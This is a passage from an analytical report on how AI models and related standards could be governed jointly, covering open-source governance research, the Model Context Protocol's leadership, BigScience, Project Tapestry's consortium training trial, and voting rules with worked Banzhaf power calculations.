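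It is hard to say how much of the recovery the new rules caused. A US National Science Foundation grant was paying for outreach, translation and community-building at the same time, which could have brought in new contributors under any system. Communities also tend to reform when things are at their worst, so some recovery might have followed anyway. Oliveira and colleagues did not compare data.table with similar projects that kept a single maintainer, and two of them belong to the project. They accept that they cannot rule out other explanations, though they think the speed of the change suggests the reform set it off.

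Even if the reform did cause the recovery, it both added code reviewers and gave more people a say in decisions. The extra reviewers alone may have shortened the backlog, and a benevolent dictator could have appointed them without giving up the final say. AI companies already have large paid staffs to share the work while a few people keep authority, so data.table's experience is a good argument against relying on one overworked volunteer but a much weaker one against control by a company.

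### Written rules and daily practice

A larger sample of projects makes common patterns easier to see, though not their causes. Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source*, compared the first and latest versions of governance files from 637 GitHub projects. They used software to identify who each rule applied to, what that person or group did, and whether the rule allowed or required it. On average, the number of role types in a file rose from 3.46 to 3.95, and the number of action types from 3.86 to 4.46. Part of the growth came from the files getting longer, but smaller increases remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of rules.

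The share of rules about founders and other project leaders hardly changed as projects added committees and new duties. The files also contained about 40 permissions for every prohibition, which suits volunteers, who can leave if a project starts giving them orders.

The evidence covers fewer real transitions than the paper's title suggests. In more than half of the 637 projects, the first and latest versions of the governance file dated from the same day, leaving 279 that had changed over a longer period. Noori and colleagues also treat posting a governance file as the start of a move towards community control, although a file can just as easily confirm a dictator's powers. They measured the text of the rules but not how well the projects did.

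Growth could explain why successful projects often have elaborate rules. A project with many users attracts contributors, and a larger group of contributors needs more rules, so success and elaborate rules would go together even if the rules didn't help. Earlier research on SourceForge, an older hosting site, found that formal rules increased as communities grew. Many of the successful projects there grew fast under a benevolent dictator. Noori and colleagues also mention research on communities that run their own game servers, where the most successful groups gave their administrators even more power. To isolate the effect of shared control, researchers would need to follow projects of similar size and growth, only some of which changed their governance.

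Some projects also follow their written rules more closely than others. The Apache Software Foundation runs an incubator that mentors new projects and eventually accepts or retires them. In *Do We Run How We Say We Run?*, Chakraborti, Atkisson and colleagues (2023) compared the incubator's 234 policies with about 724,000 emails between its projects' developers. They sorted routine activities into 42 topics, such as licensing and voting, and measured how closely the emails' wording matched the policies.

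Developers didn't give significantly more attention to topics with more rules; the correlation was 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But when they discussed a heavily regulated topic, their wording stayed closer to the rules, with a correlation of 0.74. Similar wording is only a rough sign of obedience, since people can discuss a rule at length while planning to get around it.

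Chakraborti and colleagues then looked at which of 208 projects graduated from the incubator. Neither the amount of activity on the five most regulated topics nor how closely its wording matched the rules predicted graduation. Projects whose discussion of voting stayed close to Apache's procedures were more likely to graduate, and those that spent more effort on reporting to the incubator were less likely to. Apache asks struggling projects to report more often, so the extra reporting was probably a result of their difficulties rather than the cause. Every project in the study had a management committee, so the results can't show whether a committee works better than a single maintainer.

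### The Model Context Protocol after its donation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open-source project closest to the business of frontier AI. It is a standard format that lets AI models use outside tools, such as a company's database, without special code for each combination of model and tool. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI adopted it the following March. It now has more than 170,000 tools (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026, *From TCP/IP to MCP*). In July 2025 the project's maintainers introduced formal rules, including a procedure for anyone to propose changes (Model Context Protocol blog, 2025). In December Anthropic donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects.

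The donation left the Model Context Protocol's own hierarchy in place. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, are at the top, and both are Anthropic employees. Under the project's current rules, the leads can veto any decision by the other maintainers. They also appoint and remove the six core maintainers, who steer the technical specification. The project's list of roles describes the lead position as "held for life", but one of the protocol's inventors, Justin Spahr-Summers, has already given it up. When a lead leaves, any remaining lead chooses the successor.

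The leads can't change the rules by themselves. An amendment needs votes from two-thirds of the core maintainers and approval from LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that now houses the protocol. But only a lead can propose an amendment, so even if all six core maintainers wanted a procedure for removing a lead, none of them could put it to a vote.

The maintainers gave seats to individuals instead of companies to stop any single organisation from capturing the project, according to the Model Context Protocol's original governance proposal. The effect is mixed because the rules, unlike Python's, don't limit how many maintainers may come from one employer. When Delimarsky became the second lead in April 2026, an Amazon engineer, Clare Liguori, joined the core maintainers. Soria Parra wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that the governance rules were meant to keep any one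 person from becoming a bottleneck. They may well do that, since many people can now review proposals, but they spread the work much more than the final authority.

The Agentic AI Foundation's membership is much broader, but few members have much say. It had 190 member organisations by May 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *Agentic AI Foundation Expands to 190 Member Organizations* (2026). The foundation allows only eight platinum members and charges each at least $350,000. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have held all eight places since the launch. Each appoints one person to the governing board. Gold members, the next level down, share a single seat, and the other members have none. In *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, the Linux Foundation nevertheless told the newest members that they could "directly shape emerging standards".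 They can submit proposals, but people can also do so without paying for membership.

During the foundation's "startup period", its first three years, any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new policies, further projects and an increase in the limit of eight. Bucknall and colleagues identify these members as Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. The lead maintainers' positions depend on the protocol's own rules and do not expire.

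The two organisations also share some leaders, much as OpenAI's two boards shared members. One of MCP's leads chairs the foundation's technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects, and a core maintainer co-chairs it. Nick Cooper of OpenAI, another core maintainer, sits on the foundation's board, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*. Several companies therefore influence the protocol, but the leads can still veto any decision by the other maintainers.

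Other well-known projects and standards bodies make their leaders easier to replace.

| Organisation | Who leads | How a leader can lose the position |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Two lead maintainers, appointed for life | By stepping down or becoming unable to serve |
| PyTorch, software for building AI models | A lead maintainer, on the benevolent-dictator model | A large majority of the core maintainers can remove the lead |
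| Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines | A steering committee of seven | Active contributors hold elections for two-year terms |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's technical standards | Boards that mostly serve two-year terms | A nominating committee can choose someone else, or a recall committee can remove a leader early |

PyTorch shows that a project can have a dictator and also a way to remove one. The IETF gives the most power to ordinary participants. Anyone can join its working groups, which decide by "rough consensus", sometimes gauging agreement in a room by asking people to hum. A committee of ten, drawn at random from volunteers who take part regularly, fills the leadership positions. Twenty participants who meet the same conditions can demand a recall committee, which can dismiss a leader by a three-quarters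 vote.

The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, and between 2010 and 2019 the most influential tenth of contributors wrote roughly a third or more of its draft documents. Random selection makes the leadership harder to control but doesn't give volunteers the time and money that companies have.

There is a reasonable case for concentrating power in MCP's leads, and Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse them of abusing it. A fast-growing project needs a coherent design, and leaders who don't have to bargain could insist on security measures that others would rather avoid. In one recent dispute, though, Anthropic resisted a security change. In April 2026 the firm OX Security reported that MCP's official software passed commands from a settings file straight to the operating system, so an attacker who could influence the file might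 run harmful code. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes the file is trustworthy and that developers who build on MCP must protect it, as the protocol's security policy now states. One proposed fix would have broken the way every existing tool of that type starts up, so Anthropic had a practical reason to resist it. But most of the developers who now have to protect the file had no vote on the decision.

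### Could anyone fork a frontier model?

Unhappy developers can usually fork an open-source project by copying its code and continuing it under another name. This is the main check on a benevolent dictator, who has no way to make volunteers stay. In December 2014, contributors to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, objected to Joyent's control of the project. Joyent was the company behind Node.js, and the contributors launched a fork named io.js. The two projects merged in 2015 under a new foundation, with a technical committee in charge. The fork gave the contributors enough bargaining power to change how the original was run.

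Suppose *n* dissenters could share the total cost *F* of a fork. Each of them loses *d* by staying and accepting decisions they dislike, and would lose *s* by giving up the original's users and partners. Leaving pays if

*d* > *F/n* + *s*.

If ten developers equally split the 20 units of effort needed to fork a project, and each also loses the equivalent of 1 unit by leaving the original's users behind, forking leaves each of them 3 units worse off. They should leave once the maintainer's decisions make each of them worse off than that. A sensible maintainer will usually give way before then, which may be one reason why van Rossum so often followed the community.

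For MCP, *F* is still low but *s* is very high. Anyone may copy the specification, but a protocol is useful only if other people's models and tools also follow it. Bucknall and colleagues think a rival version is probably infeasible, partly because many of the companies that might fund one already support MCP through the foundation. MCP's lead maintainers can therefore go further against people's wishes than van Rossum could before people gain by leaving.

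*F* is also enormous for a frontier model. Most dissenters can't copy the model because its developer keeps the weights private. Those who have a copy would soon fall behind unless they could afford to train a successor. Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and developers have since used far more computing power. Groups have jointly built smaller language models for much less, but these can't replace a frontier model for members who need one.

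The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI may be the closest thing to a fork in frontier AI. They took their knowledge but not OpenAI's models, and they needed investors to pay for new ones. Few dissenters could raise that much money, so most would have to rely on whatever written rights they had.

That makes removal procedures and the right to propose amendments more important for a shared model than for ordinary software. Members could also demand the right to copy the weights, training code and data if the group broke up. This right would make the maintainer take their objections more seriously, though only members who could afford to train the next model would gain much from it.

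## Which AI models have been governed jointly, and how did it go?

Several groups have built language models together, but few have shared final authority over one. BigScience, the best-known collaboration, had more than 1,000 participants, but one company kept final authority. Project Tapestry, which began in 2026, has promised its partners a joint governing board but is still setting it up.

### Five ways to organise an open model

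For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects that had released language model weights. They started with 250 heavily downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, noticed that community-run projects were missing, and added several they already knew about. Jointly built models therefore make up a small part of what people use, and the 14 projects are varied but not representative.

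The projects fell into five groups.

| Form | Example | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | The company |
| One research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, within its funders' conditions |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X, a German consortium that built Teuken-7B | The partners, under their project agreements |
| Volunteers backed by a nonprofit | EleutherAI | The nonprofit for the main tools, the volunteers for their own projects |
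| Volunteers backed by a company | BigScience (Hugging Face) and Aya (Cohere) | The sponsoring company |

Only the consortium of institutes comes close to joint governance, but the funder's terms limit what the partners can decide. Linåker and colleagues warn that complicated agreements between partners can easily hinder openness.

In all five groups, the number of people who could take part depended heavily on the stage of the work. Few outsiders helped with pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Many more joined after release, when they could adapt the model, test it or build products with it. At SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, the internal team does most of the training because, according to its interviewee, hardly anyone else in Poland has the expertise. In consultation exercises, by contrast, people tend to take part in the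 design and then lose influence after launch. In open models, most people join after somebody else has chosen the data, the goals and the size of the model, and they can change only their own copies.

### BigScience and BLOOM

The company Hugging Face launched BigScience in 2021 as a year-long workshop to build a large multilingual model in public. The organisers sent 200 to 300 personal invitations, then opened the workshop to everyone. One organiser told Linåker and colleagues about deliberately looking for people beyond existing contacts, such as researchers in South America. People from 66 countries and 250 organisations contributed.

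Participants split into working groups on subjects such as data and modelling, and these groups made some real decisions. For example, any three or more people who spoke a language fluently could add it to the model if they agreed to choose the sources and guide how the project processed them. The finished model, BLOOM, covered 46 human languages.

Hugging Face made the larger decisions. Between 12 and 45 of its employees worked on the project full-time, and its chief scientific officer, Thomas Wolf, had the final say. The French government supplied the computing power through subsidised time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, and only Hugging Face dealt with the machine's administrators. A working group could recommend a different design but could not get it trained unless Hugging Face agreed. Garrido-Merchán's warning about sharing one layer while leaving another in one party's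 hands applies here.

An interviewee from EleutherAI thought that BigScience was a poor way to run research, and that its committees took a great deal of time and ended in compromise rather than agreement. This is one participant's impression, but it matches Hansmann's argument that owners who want different things have great difficulty deciding together. It is weaker evidence against joint governance than it first appears, because the groups had to talk at length but had no binding vote, and a company could settle any dispute.

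BigScience released BLOOM in July 2022. With 176 billion weights, it was about the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced two years earlier. Anyone could download it, but the licence banned certain uses, including giving medical advice and predicting for the police whether somebody would commit a crime. People who adapted the model had to pass these restrictions on to their users. The licence was BigScience's only lasting control over BLOOM, and it was weak because nobody can watch what people do with a copy on their own machines, and the main remedy for a breach is to go to court.

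The workshop ended on schedule, and BigScience never trained a successor to BLOOM. Some participants later made a version of BLOOM that followed instructions better, and Hugging Face used a similar approach with another company, ServiceNow, to build models that write code. According to an organiser, BigScience's message channels still help people start new projects.

After publishing the weights, the group had little left to govern. It could no longer decide who had access or shut the model down, and it had no revenue to divide. Its users were also likely to move on, since earlier research that Linåker and colleagues cite found that people on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon leave for a newer one. A group that forms to make one model has much less reason to maintain rules and keep people to enforce them than fishermen who return to the same grounds every year.

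### Partners with the same owner

Some institutions have found it easier to build a model together because they already answer to the same authority. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. ETH Zurich runs the supercomputing centre, and one federal board oversees both universities, so a shared authority could have settled disputes between the partners over money or machines.

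The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026) records the lessons Antoine Bosselut of EPFL drew from Apertus for other coalitions. A coalition needs a purpose beyond producing one more model, and it should be careful about the expectations it raises. It also needs ways of collecting data and testing models that will last into a second and third version, which is where BigScience fell short.

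Three US national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, spent about a year building a joint prototype called Chandler. They trained a shared model without moving their private data between sites, according to insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* (2025). Sandia led the work, and a single federal programme funded it. Chandler is good evidence that separate institutions can train one model while keeping their data on site. But it offers little evidence about partners with different funders and different goals for the model, the harder problem that Project Tapestry has taken on.

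### How Project Tapestry trains a shared model

Tapestry is a project that the AI Alliance launched in April 2026, with the computer scientist Yann LeCun as chief science adviser. The AI Alliance is a nonprofit coalition that IBM and Meta founded in 2023 and that now has more than 200 member organisations. Tapestry's partners would train one shared base model. Each partner could then train it further for its own country, language or industry, and would own and control the resulting version, called a derivative. The organisers call this sovereignty, meaning that a country or institution can run and change its AI without another party's permission.

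About 30 researchers and other specialists met in Paris in May to plan the design. An AI Alliance (2026) reference document calls the method consortium training, and it works in a repeating cycle:

1. A central coordinator sends every partner the current weights of the base model.
2. Each partner continues training the whole model on its own machines with its own data, for hundreds or thousands of steps.
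3. The partner subtracts the weights it received from the weights it now has. It returns only this difference, called an update.
4. The coordinator reviews the updates, combines the ones it accepts and sends out the improved base.

In the simplest version, if the base has weights *θ* and partner *i* finishes with *θᵢ*, the update is Δ*ᵢ* = *θᵢ* − *θ*. The new base is then

*θ* + *s*₁Δ₁ + *s*₂Δ₂ + … + *sₙ*Δ*ₙ*,

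where the shares *s* add up to 1 and determine how much each partner counts. Suppose one of the model's billions of weights starts at 0.50. Partner A's training raises it to 0.60, partner B's lowers it to 0.48, and the two count equally. The new value is 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.54.

In an ordinary data centre, chips exchange information after every step or every few steps, through extremely fast connections. Tapestry's partners communicate so rarely that the public internet is fast enough. Each update also blends the effects of many steps, so it reveals less about any particular document. Some risk remains, though. At an event in New York in June, Dean Wampler of IBM, who co-leads the project's architecture, named stopping the model from memorising private data as one of the hard problems, according to the AI Alliance's *The Week AI Sovereignty Became an Engineering Discipline*.

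Partners don't all have to share data on the same terms. One could publish its data, while another could let the consortium train on a collection but not redistribute it. A partner with sensitive records could keep them on its own systems and send back only model updates, or use them only in its own derivative model, which the consortium would never see. A ministry and a newspaper publisher could therefore both take part under the laws and contracts that already bind them.

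### Anti-capture and the power to merge

Tapestry's designers use the term "anti-capture" for protection against one participant taking control. Christopher Nguyen, the project's chief architect, told the Paris workshop that partners shouldn't have things "yanked" from them because somebody else changed their business model. He wanted the architecture, rather than promises or policy, to guarantee this. A partner that already has the base, its own data and its own derivative can carry on if the consortium collapses or turns against it.

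This does more to protect a partner's ability to leave than its influence while it stays. A departing partner would keep a working model but, like anyone who forks a frontier model, would need a lot of money to replace it.

The project's prototype code also limits influence inside the consortium. According to the AI Alliance's *Tapestry Consortium Training PoC*, the coordinator can reject updates that fall below a minimum quality and cap any participant's weight. Suppose three partners do 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the training, and the cap is 40 per cent. If the other two share the remainder in proportion to their work, the final weights are 40, 40 and 20 per cent. The largest partner can no longer outweigh the others combined, but the base also makes less use of that partner's work. A partner might get around the cap by joining through two subsidiaries. The prototype is a small demonstration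 and, according to its documentation, doesn't provide governance for a working consortium.

Somebody also has to decide which updates to accept. Wampler proposed review rights like those of open-source maintainers, along with a recorded history of contributions that would let the consortium roll back a single update. Rolling back is harder for a model than for software. If the consortium discovers in March that a partner's January update came from data it had no right to use, the coordinator can subtract that update from the current base. But the other partners have been training from that base since January, so their later updates carry some of the bad update's influence. Removing it completely would mean returning to the version from before the January merge and repeating two months of work. The innocent partners would have to redo most of that work and might prefer to leave the bad update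 in.

Wampler's *Consortium Training* (2026) shows a single central node coordinating tens of partners. Whoever runs that node would be in a position rather like that of the Model Context Protocol's lead maintainers, who can veto other people's decisions. The AI Alliance's *Base Model Training Work Group* listed as unsettled who decides how often partners contribute and how to weight their contributions without enabling capture. The frequency and weighting of contributions determine whose training shapes the model.

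At the launch, the AI Alliance promised Tapestry a board of representatives from "major contributing organizations". Tapestry would be jointly governed if that board could overrule the coordinator. The board could also favour partners with the most data and machines, depending on how the project defines a major contribution. Under the Alliance's general rules, however, which are older than Tapestry, the Alliance itself governs the projects it manages and project leaders make the everyday decisions, which must be open and driven by the community.

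The people in charge of Tapestry currently come from a small group, as is usual for new projects. According to the AI Alliance, Anthony Annunziata of IBM chairs the board of the nonprofit that hosts Tapestry, and Nguyen, who runs the AI company Aitomatic, is also a board member. The promised board would matter more later, if a partner such as India disagreed with the founders about what the base should learn.

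The AI Alliance announced no charter in its *Blogs* posts up to 5 November 2026. At the end of that month, its roadmap still listed the initial governance and legal entity as current work. A provisional working group is responsible for turning the project's principles into decision-making rules and safeguards against capture, according to the Alliance's *Project Tapestry* technical site.

Tapestry's plan also has an incentive problem. The Alliance's standard licence for models allows anyone to use and adapt them. If the shared base carries that licence, a country that contributes nothing can download it and build its own derivative, as a partner can. Partners would still gain some influence over the base, and it would probably work better in their languages if they trained it on their own data. It is uncertain whether these benefits are worth the cost of the computing. The plan is therefore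 weak on proportional benefits, one of the best supported of Ostrom's principles.

### What happened in Milestone Zero

Tapestry's first trial, Milestone Zero, finished on 1 September 2026. According to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), it used four sites: BharatGen, a government-backed AI programme in India; Monash University in Australia; and one each in Sydney and Virginia. BharatGen and Monash trained together in one of two experiments. The sites exchanged weights but no training data. BharatGen and Monash share no employer, country or hardware, so the trial went beyond what Chandler had shown.

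The first finding was that halving the number of times the sites merged their work, with the total amount of training held constant, made the result about a third worse. This effect may change in size with larger models and more partners, but it already complicates the project's promise of independence. Partners who merge less often can work at their own pace and reveal less about their data, but they get a worse model.

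Frequent merging also makes human review difficult. If ten partners train for 100,000 steps and merge every 500, the coordinator receives 2,000 updates. Each update is a list of billions of numbers, which nobody can read the way a maintainer reads a change to a program. Automatic tests would have to do nearly all of the checking, so the people who wrote the tests would have much of the power that reviewers have in open-source software.

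Unequal computing power caused a second problem. The Indian site had more chips and a better network than the Australian one, so it finished its data first, having merged only a couple of its partner's updates. Equal votes on a board would not have changed this. Slowing the faster partner down would help the slower one contribute, but it would leave expensive chips idle and need the faster partner's consent. The designers could instead let the slower partner train less between merges, which would keep both in step but give the slower one a smaller part in the result.

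The system coped well with interruptions. When one site lost contact, the other continued from the latest update it had received, and neither waited for the other beyond a set limit. A consortium could therefore keep training if a partner suddenly left, at least in a run of this size.

The most awkward result concerned the cultural training that is supposed to make national derivatives worthwhile. The project's test design, as the AI Alliance describes it, compares three versions of a model: the original, one trained further on ordinary text in the relevant language, and one trained on text chosen for its cultural content. All three answer questions from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades to compare attitudes between countries. The ordinary-text version separates the effect of the cultural content from the effect of training on more text in that language.

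In Milestone Zero, cultural training changed the model's survey answers but did not significantly change its behaviour in open-ended use. For example, a model might agree on a questionnaire that family duties come before a career, but give a student the same advice about taking a job abroad as it did before the training. A partner that had only the survey scores would think its derivative reflected local values, but its citizens would notice hardly any difference. The AI Alliance (2026) announced in October that its teams had "demonstrated cultural alignment" but did not mention the open-ended result, which the project's main page explains prominently.

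Partners may still be able to make useful derivatives by training a model in local law or medicine, or by teaching it which requests to refuse. The trial did not show that these methods fail, but it is still unproven that each country can have a model with its own values.

A second stage, Milestone One, was due to run from September to November 2026. The plan was to move from two sites to many, to work out how often very unequal partners should merge, and to close the gap between survey answers and behaviour. The partners would also turn a first draft of the data rules into a framework they could sign. The Alliance announced no results from this stage in its posts up to 5 November.

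### How far these models are from the frontier

None of the jointly built models here is a frontier model. When BLOOM came out, it was about two years behind OpenAI in size alone. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion weights, and Teuken-7B has about 7 billion. At its release, Apertus did about as well as comparable open models on multilingual tests. That makes it useful for a Swiss hospital or school, but few programmers would give up the best commercial models for it.

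Much of the gap is due to money. BLOOM's supercomputer time was worth around €3 million, while GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. The AI Alliance estimates that training a frontier model in the usual way takes a budget of at least $200 million. It hopes partners can combine machines and data they already have, so that none of them needs to raise that much alone. But many small data centres can't match one large one if they spend their time waiting for each other, and differences in hardware quickly began to matter in Milestone Zero.

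Several groups have avoided the cost of training from scratch by building on existing models. AI Singapore trained the first version of SEA-LION itself but based later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. SpeakLeash built its Polish model on one from the French company Mistral, and Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, used Llama. These groups got more capable models for their money, but they now depend on companies that decide alone whether to release a successor and on what terms.

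Tapestry also plans to start with another developer's open weights, while making sure it can replace them later. Its roadmap calls for training a small model from scratch by the end of 2026, with the first uses by governments and industry in the first half of 2027. It would attempt a frontier-scale model in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the partners find enough computing power, data and capital.

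That schedule matters because the project's organisers argue that people won't adopt a locally controlled model if it is much worse than the leading ones. If they are right, a consortium that shares power fairly over a mediocre model will have little effect on who controls AI. Governments might still fund and use such a model for work they can't send to a foreign company, such as handling confidential records. That would be worthwhile, but much less than the project aims to achieve.

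### When a seat at the table means little

The most common complaint about such arrangements is that involving many participants can make one party's control look like a joint decision. In *Beyond the Facade*, the human rights lawyer van Geuns calls participation an "empty window display" unless it redistributes power.

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for the United Nations University, examines what it would take for an AI system to count as a digital public good, a label for open technology that serves development goals and meets certain safeguards. No AI system had yet received formal recognition under the label's standard. In a foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, distinguishes between a system's licence and the people it benefits. An open licence gives everyone permission to use a model, but many people still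 can't use it because the data, machines and expertise are elsewhere.

The same reasoning applies to seats and votes, which are also formal rights. BigScience's working groups had a recognised role, but they couldn't run the supercomputer. They could later download BLOOM, but they still had no machine on which to train the next model. A small country on Tapestry's board could be in a similar position if the coordinator's staff wrote the quality tests and the country's slow data centre contributed little to each merge.

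Many volunteers joined BigScience to learn skills, publish research or get their language into a large model. They could do all of that without controlling the project, so it would be unfair to dismiss it as a sham because they lacked control. They may also have been better off with a company in charge, since somebody had to settle the design before the time on the supercomputer ran out.

The partners risk being unable to take those decisions back. PyTorch's core maintainers can remove their leader. Tapestry's partners would have similar power under a charter that let them replace the coordinator, see why it rejected an update and change the cap on influence. They would also need a second site able to do the coordinator's job, because a vote to replace it would achieve little if nobody else had the machines.

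## How can joint governors take decisions?

The members of a joint project must decide how many of them need to support a proposal for it to pass, and whether their votes count equally. Project Tapestry was still working on the rules for its promised board in November 2026. International organisations have tried many voting rules since the nineteenth century, and governments created a few of these organisations to share an expensive technology.

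### Five ways to decide

Under unanimity, a proposal passes only if every member supports it, so each member has a veto. A simple majority means more than half the votes, and a supermajority means some larger quota, such as two-thirds. Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others, usually because they pay more or use the resource more, and a group can combine it with any quota. In groups that work by consensus, the chair looks for a proposal that nobody will openly oppose, without counting votes. This gives every member an informal veto but discourages members from using it over small objections.

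In the decades after the Second World War, about 45 per cent of international organisations used majority voting, 35 per cent unanimity and 20 per cent weighted voting, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). These figures are approximate, because the overview is an informal note by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Small organisations and security alliances tend to choose unanimity, because states join more readily when nobody can outvote them. Powerful states often want weighted votes. The United States refused to join the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get them.

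A unanimity rule protects a member only while the others need that member. In the 1990s, some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade objected to proposed new commitments. The major trading powers withdrew from the agreement and signed a new treaty creating the World Trade Organization. The objectors then had to join the new organization or lose the benefits of trading with those powers under the old agreement. The leading members of an AI consortium could put the same pressure on a small partner, provided they could take the model with them.

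Consensus has a mixed record. The overview cites a survey of about 1,000 delegates to about 50 international organisations, in which organisations with consensus rules tended to be rated lower at solving problems. This is a correlation based on opinions, and the organisations with the hardest problems may also be the ones that insist on consensus.

### What a higher quota costs

Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* reproduces a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained how a group might choose its quota. They counted two kinds of cost to each member. External costs are the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against its interests. These fall as the quota rises and reach zero at unanimity, since a member can then block anything that would harm it. Decision costs are the time and effort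 of getting enough members to agree, and they rise with the quota. If *k* members must agree, the best rule is the value of *k* that makes

*C*(*k*) + *D*(*k*)

as small as possible, where *C* is the external cost and *D* the decision cost.

The time and effort needed to reach a decision rise especially fast as the voting rule approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs five votes out of eight and one member demands too much, the others can seek another member's vote instead. If it needs all eight, no member can be replaced, so each can hold out for most of the gain. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that members would then benefit from being stubborn, and that large groups would hardly ever reach agreement.

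The best quota therefore depends on what the group is deciding. Suppose eight members face the following costs, in invented units.

| Members who must agree | Cost of deciding | Harm from a price change | Total | Harm from publishing the weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | **8** | 60 | 64 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 35 | 41 |
| 7 | 12 | 2 | 14 | 15 | **27** |
| 8 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

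Five votes are best for a price change, because an outvoted member loses little. Seven are best for publishing the weights, because nobody can reverse it. Buchanan and Tullock's own example of a decision that needs a high quota was a change to a town's planning rules, where nearly all the neighbours may have to agree before an owner can change how a plot is used.

In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making* (Econlib), Buchanan and Tullock accepted that letting one person decide would be the most efficient rule if decision costs were all that mattered. This is close to Hansmann's argument for owners who want the same thing. A single maintainer needs very little time or effort to reach agreement, but everyone else bears the external costs.

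The theory fits an AI consortium imperfectly. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that members choose the quota before they know who will be in the majority, but a country with half the votes can expect to win most decisions and will want a low quota. They also treated unanimity as safe, which is true only when doing nothing is harmless. If a running model turns out to be dangerous and stopping it requires everyone's consent, any one member can keep it running.

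### Votes and voting power

Suppose members A, B, C and D hold 52, 18, 15 and 15 votes. A has almost three times as many votes as B, but how much more influence A has depends on the quota. The Banzhaf index, a common measure of influence, is a member's share of all the cases in which somebody's vote is decisive.

To calculate it, as *Voting power indices* explains, list every group of members with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is critical to a group if the group would lose without it. If *cᵢ* is the number of groups to which member *i* is critical, its index is

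*cᵢ* / (*c*_A + *c*_B + *c*_C + *c*_D).

With a simple majority, A wins alone or with any combination of the other three, which makes eight winning groups. A is critical to all of them and nobody else is critical to any, so the indices are 1, 0, 0 and 0, although the other three together hold 48 per cent of the votes.

At a two-thirds threshold, A needs one partner, and any member will do, since even 52 + 15 makes 67. Seven groups now win: A with one other member (three groups), A with two others (three more), and all four together. A is critical to all seven. B is critical only to the group of A and B, because any larger winning group would still win without it, and the same is true of C and D in their pairs with A. That makes 7 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 10 critical cases, so the indices are 7/10, 1/10, 1/10 and 1/10.

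With a threshold of 85 per cent, A and B together have 70 votes and need either C or D to reach 85. A, C and D have only 82, so they lose. The winning groups are A, B and C; A, B and D; and all four. A and B are each critical to all three groups, while C and D are each critical to one. The indices are therefore 3/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. B now has as much power as A and three times as much as C, although it has only three more votes than C.

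| Votes needed | Winning groups, out of 16 possible | A (52) | B (18) | C (15) | D (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least two-thirds | 7 | 7/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| At least 85 | 3 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| All 100 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

As the quota rises, the members share power more evenly, but fewer combinations of them can pass anything, as the second column shows.

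In practice, too, some members have votes but no power. Moravian University's *Calculating Power* describes a county board in New York State where three of the six districts had votes but could never affect a result, because every winning group needed two of the three larger districts. Members can also gain power as their share of the votes falls. When the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, changed its rules in the 1970s, 38 countries ended up with a smaller share of the votes but a higher Banzhaf index, according to research cited in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025).

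The IMF requires 85 per cent of votes for its most important decisions, and only the United States has enough votes to block them alone. But *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund* argues that this rule works against the United States if it wants to play an active role, because the rule limits its power to get policies accepted. The paper recommends simple majorities for every decision. Whether a large member should agree depends on whether it cares more about blocking other members' proposals or passing its own. In the four-member example, A can block everything at any of these quotas, so a higher quota only reduces its power to pass proposals.

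The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, although real members form alliances. If C and D always voted together, they would act as one member with 30 votes. At a quota of 85, A, B and this bloc would all have to agree, so the bloc's index would be 1/3, up from the combined 1/4 that C and D have when they vote separately. The index also does not account for who may put a proposal to the vote. In the Model Context Protocol, only the lead maintainers may do so when the proposal would change the rules.

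### Why release and pause need different rules

Suppose eight members are deciding whether to release a model that is safe enough, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of approving it. If the vote must be unanimous, the release has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of passing, so the group would block it more often than not. If six votes were enough, the chance would be 96 per cent.

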